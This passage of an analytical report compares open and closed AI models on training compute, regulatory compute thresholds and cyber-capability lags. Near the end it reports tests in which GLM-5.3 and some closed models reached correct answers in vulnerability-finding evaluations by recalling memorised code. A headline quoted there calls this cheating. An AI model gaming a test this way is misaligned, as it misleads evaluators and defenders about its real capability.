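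GPT-5 is the hardest case to classify. Epoch AI argued that it used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was short of time, experimental compute and data for reinforcement learning. The scores would suggest the opposite, since GPT-5 is the better model, but the argument gives no FLOP figure. The later estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is labelled "speculative", which Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, uses to mean that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. That range, 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, includes Kimi K2.5's compute. Kimi K2.5's threefold efficiency advantage over GPT-5 is therefore a weak result even if the GPT-5 estimate was not inferred from scores. If it was, the advantage measures only how far Kimi K2.5 is from the curve.

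Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much the company had scaled up, without using benchmark scores. It describes xAI's public statements as often vague. The calculation came to 246 million hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP may well be too high, because it implies that the chips ran at 56 percent of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical. The typical range would give 2.7 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 46 to 76 times Kimi K2.5's compute instead of 86.

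### The 11 imputed models in the China comparison

Epoch AI's January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other developers included imputed compute figures for 11 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had kept these figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most. Adding them to the comparison didn't noticeably change the main results.

This is reassuring about the growth rates. The trend lines are fitted to 109 models released over seven years, during which compute outside China rose roughly 60,000-fold, so a twofold error in a few of the points barely changes their slopes. A lag is more sensitive to such errors because it can depend on a single model at a single date. Imputed figures can also all be wrong in the same direction, since they come from the same curves, and a shared error of a factor of 2.2 would move the whole closed frontier by about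 six months.

Epoch AI defends including the 11 models on the grounds that the analysis is better when it covers such important ones. This is a good argument, because the closed developers with the strongest models often disclose the least. A dataset with only counted figures therefore leaves out much of the frontier and makes closed compute look lower than it was. Denain's trend lines, for instance, omit o1 and many other top models for lack of compute estimates. Including a rough figure for GPT-4o probably gives a more accurate picture of compute growth than leaving the model out.

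The defence doesn't apply to comparisons between compute and scores. Epoch AI warns users in its documentation to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, and comparing a compute lag with a score lag is such an analysis.

### Recomputing a lag without imputed figures

Epoch AI's database has a field called "Training compute estimation method", which lets users filter out imputed figures. The confidence labels can't replace this field because they describe the likely size of the error, not its source. For example, Grok 4's figure is speculative but not imputed. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, although its May 2026 table rates the GPT-4 estimate "likely".

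The field may not catch figures like those for Inflection-2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so an analyst also has to read the notes on each closed model that could set the date. Tagging every figure as counted, partly imputed or imputed then makes it easy to calculate the lag both ways. For Llama 3.1 405B the difference is large:

| Closed figures included | First closed model to match Llama 3.1 405B | Compute lag |
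|---|---|---|
| No imputed figures | Grok 3, February 2025 | 7 months ahead |
| Imputed figures added | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 months behind |
| Partly imputed figures added too | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 7 to 8 months behind |

The evidence can't settle whether Meta was ahead of or behind closed developers in July 2024, because the answer depends on compute figures inferred wholly or partly from benchmark scores. Giving only one of these lags hides the most important assumption. If Moonshot AI used 35 trillion tokens to train Kimi K3, excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reduce Kimi K3's lag from 25 months to 23, because Grok-2 would become the reference.

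### Evidence from chips, cost, power and serving speed

Counted estimates have errors too, but those errors don't depend on how well the model scores. Epoch AI estimated Llama 3 70B's training compute in two ways, getting 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from hardware. For Nvidia's open model Nemotron-4 340B, the two methods gave 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such agreement confirms the estimate because the two methods use different inputs.

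The 2025 list gives GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure apparently imputed from its scores. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used evidence including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, training took between 9.3 × 10²⁵ and 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.7 × 10²⁶. The imputed figure is below the low end of this range, which takes every input at its minimum.

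Epoch AI's May 2026 table puts GPT-4.5's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁶, six times the imputed figure. This raises GPT-4.5 from 11 times Kimi K2.5's compute to 66 times. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a factor of six corresponds to 13 months of growth. The imputed figure was too low, although Epoch AI had worried that imputation would overestimate compute for later models. One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 was far larger than any model in the accuracy test, so the analysts had to extend the curves well beyond their data.

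Training cost gives a rougher estimate of compute. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided a budget of 20 million euros by 1.9 euros per H100-hour and assumed 30 percent of peak speed, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reported figure was less than 20 million euros, so the true compute may be lower, but at 50 percent of peak speed the full 20 million would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP from Anthropic's hint that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

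Company accounts can set an upper limit on the cost of a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed their spending on compute, and Epoch AI matches each period's spending with the models released a quarter later, because developers pay for training months before a release. The totals include experiments, so a single run must have cost less.

Disclosed power likewise sets an upper limit on training compute, but an even looser one. Epoch AI converted the total electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Running all of them for 100 days at 40 percent of peak would perform 5.9 × 10²⁷ operations, 12 times the estimate for Grok 4, so the limit excludes very little. Power and cost figures also can't be used to check a compute estimate if they were derived from it. Epoch AI calculated its figures of 310 gigawatt-hours and $490 million for Grok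 4 from the same 246 million chip-hours as its FLOP figure.

For a model with no hardware reports, price and speed offer some evidence. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* explains that Epoch AI approximates a model's size from its price and the number of tokens it produces per second. A larger model costs more to run and usually answers more slowly. But developers choose their own profit margins and can speed up a model with better software or more chips. Even with a parameter count, the analyst still has to guess the number of training tokens to calculate training compute.

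## Choosing the estimate that fits the decision

### Rules triggered by training compute

A developer's legal duties can depend on a model's training compute. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

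Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers calculate the total from parameters and tokens or from hardware usage, with an error of up to 30 percent.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3 percent below the threshold, which GPT-4 passed in March 2023. But that estimate matches the pre-training count for 33 trillion tokens, so it appears to leave out reinforcement learning, which the Act includes. Adding 6 percent for reinforcement learning, as R1 used, would bring V4 Pro to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding 40 percent, as Kimi K2 Thinking used, would bring it to 1.36 × 10²⁵. V4 Pro is therefore probably above the threshold, though a modest error in the estimate could change that. The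 Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and whether V4 Pro appears on it depends largely on records that only DeepSeek has.

For later open models, it helps to turn the threshold into an amount of text. This table uses the number of active parameters and counts pre-training only:

| Open model | Released | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Training tokens used |
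|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 52 trillion | 30.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 34 trillion | About 33 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 16 trillion | Undisclosed |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 42 trillion | Undisclosed |

Kimi K3 is very likely above the threshold, because it would stay below only if Moonshot AI had trained it on about half as much text as Kimi K2.5. GLM-5.3 could be on either side.

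A regulator who wants to know how long open models took to reach the rule's threshold needs the compute lag at 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, an open model trained with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4. V4 Pro's compute lag of 37 months is not useful here because other open models had crossed the threshold long before it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3 passed that level in February 2025, and no open model with a compute figure had done so by May 2026. Kimi K3 would need to be trained on 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

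The score lag gives the wrong answer to these questions. Kimi K2.5 scores within two ECI points of GPT-5, but of the two, only GPT-5 is estimated to have used more training compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is also above the threshold, although it scores 19 points lower than Kimi K2.5, so the rule treats the weaker of the two open models as the riskier one. Such errors will become more common as training methods improve. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with less compute than the threshold about eight months after GPT-4's release.

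The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria. Scores matter to that decision only as evidence about a particular model. For the presumption, an analyst should report the FLOP estimate as a share of the threshold, with its error and the stages of training it covers.

### Time to prepare for a dangerous capability

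Cyber defenders need to know how soon after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model it will appear in one that anyone can download. Developers of closed models can monitor users, fix safeguards and withdraw a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can make a released model harder to find, but they can't undo the release, and the developer can't make users install a fix.

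Using the compute lag to plan cyber defenses would be dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Adding V4 Pro's compute lag of 37 months would put a downloadable equivalent in May 2029. But by September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 already had strong capabilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their account is better evidence on the timing than on how the products compare. Between the two dates, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

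The UK's AISI calls this interval preparation time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five.

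The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 hosts, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on this attack is therefore longer than seven months, which is outside the headline range.

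AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The target networks also have no active defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, which makes the comparison least precise for the skills that matter most. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be shorter.

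Lower prices could shorten the lag further. At list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although extra runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

A longer estimate came out in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart give the scores behind the estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

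Those six to seven months are counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the model on 14 August, when only selected security partners had access. The first closed models to score above it came out in April, so by the plain definition of a score lag it was about four months behind when it was announced, and slightly more when the weights came out. Both figures are useful, but a defender planning for the next Mythos Preview needs the four months, which is roughly how long the capability took to spread. The six to seven months are the age of the best downloadable capability in October.

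The choice of cyber test can make the lag disappear. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Cyber ECI, it is 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Memory may help on tests of known code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which models looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. Code that GLM-5.3 recalled from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, though in some of them the model had already found the flaw. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so it's unclear whether memory shortens the measured lag or just raises the scores of open and closed models alike.

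Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and the model completed three. Closed models began to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

For a specific harm, a direct demonstration may be more useful than any lag estimate. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Mozilla can see from this that it has to ship fixes faster, without knowing which closed model could do it first.

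Preparation time also depends on the attacker's hardware. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the general lag at 4.4 months. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips in its configuration for running it. A criminal group with one GPU is therefore more than 4.4 months behind unless it rents hardware, but a state is not.

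An estimate of the cyber lag should include the type of task, the date the weights became available to download, and the hardware needed. Defenders should plan for the short end of the range, because preparing too early is a much less serious mistake than preparing too late.

### Forecasts and chip export controls

Forecasting whether developers with little compute can keep up requires separate estimates of how much less compute they have and how much more they get out of each FLOP. Export controls on AI chips directly affect how much compute developers have. The score lag combines both factors, and the compute lag leaves out what developers get out of each FLOP.

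*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that compute matters less than it used to because each extra dollar of training buys a smaller advantage over open models. It also argues that closed developers' lead in pre-training data is largely an illusion, since most of the text comes from the public web. Kimi K2.5 seems to support the claim about compute, because it nearly matched GPT-5 with an estimated eleventh of the compute. If a developer can do that every time, export controls won't hold it back much. The claim about data is weaker for reasoning models, whose developers need practice tasks and automatic scoring that they can't simply collect from the web.

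A short score lag is also compatible with compute mattering a great deal, because closed models improve so fast. Suppose both sides are equally efficient and their compute grows at the same rate. The lag then stays constant:

score lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(compute ratio) / log₁₀(yearly growth of effective compute)

The table applies the formula to 15-fold growth, which follows from the usual estimates, and to the 33-fold growth implied by recent ECI scores:

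| Closed developers' compute advantage | Score lag at 15-fold growth | Score lag at 33-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 20-fold | 13 months | 10 months |
| 40-fold | 16 months | 13 months |

Even a tenfold compute disadvantage produces a lag of less than a year. If open developers are also three times as efficient, as Kimi K2.5 appeared to be relative to GPT-5, the lag falls to four or five months, close to what analysts observe. But the threefold advantage comes from comparing scores, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

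The table also shows why the score lag is a poor test of export controls. Halving open developers' compute adds only two to three months to the lag. Epoch AI's strict and lenient rules for catching up differ by two months, so an analyst could easily miss the effect. A constant lag might mean that the controls do nothing, or that they have stopped open developers from catching up.

The compute lag is no better, because it drops by more than a year when an open model passes GPT-4's level. An analyst could mistake such a drop for an effect of policy.

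Export controls restrict a company's whole supply of chips, while both lags describe single models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that those two companies use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A reduced chip supply could therefore slow their research before it shrinks the models they publish.

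The main objection to treating a short lag as evidence that open developers don't need much compute is that they rely on closed developers who have it. If the whole threefold efficiency advantage came from training on closed models' outputs, and closed developers cut off access, the lag would grow by four to five months, more than if open developers lost half their compute. This is an upper limit, since sparse designs and uncounted compute may explain part of the advantage, but it suggests that access to the leading models could matter as much as access to chips.

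*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) takes this dependence to an extreme. In its scenario, a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion in 2030. The cost of matching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million, because developers can build on each newly released open model. The ratio of the two costs grows from about 40 to several thousand. These figures are assumptions, and a developer spending $5 million still needs someone else to train and release the model it starts from. That figure would therefore be a poor guide to what an independent developer has to spend.

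Epoch AI thinks the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Smuggled chips or rented cloud computing could weaken these constraints, and the longer term is less certain. Leading companies may also use their own models to speed up research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

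A forecast for Chinese developers doesn't necessarily apply to open models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones. If the strongest open developers stop publishing their weights, the open lag will grow even if none of them loses any compute.

Extrapolating the lag can produce absurd forecasts. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's estimate that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But the bigger problem is the assumption that open models will keep improving faster even as they catch up and have less to copy from closed models.

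### What to report with a lag

Anyone publishing a lag should name the open model and its release date, state the rule for catching up, say how many of the compute figures are imputed, separate public from private tests, and give a range. For Kimi K2.5, that looks like this:

| | Compute lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 |
| Catch-up rule | First closed model with more training compute (GPT-4) | First closed model with a higher ECI (GPT-5) |
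| Imputed compute figures | 0 of the 2 that set the lag | None used |
| Public and private tests | Not applicable | Combined in the ECI |
| Estimate | 34 months | 6 months |
| Range | 23 to 46 months | 2 to 10 months |

The ranges cover other reasonable reference models and, for the score lag, a correction of up to four months for private tests. They are not statistical confidence intervals. The correction comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which covers many models, so it may be wrong for Kimi K2.5. Estimating Kimi K2.5's own lag on private tests would be better, but that requires results for the closed models on the same tests.
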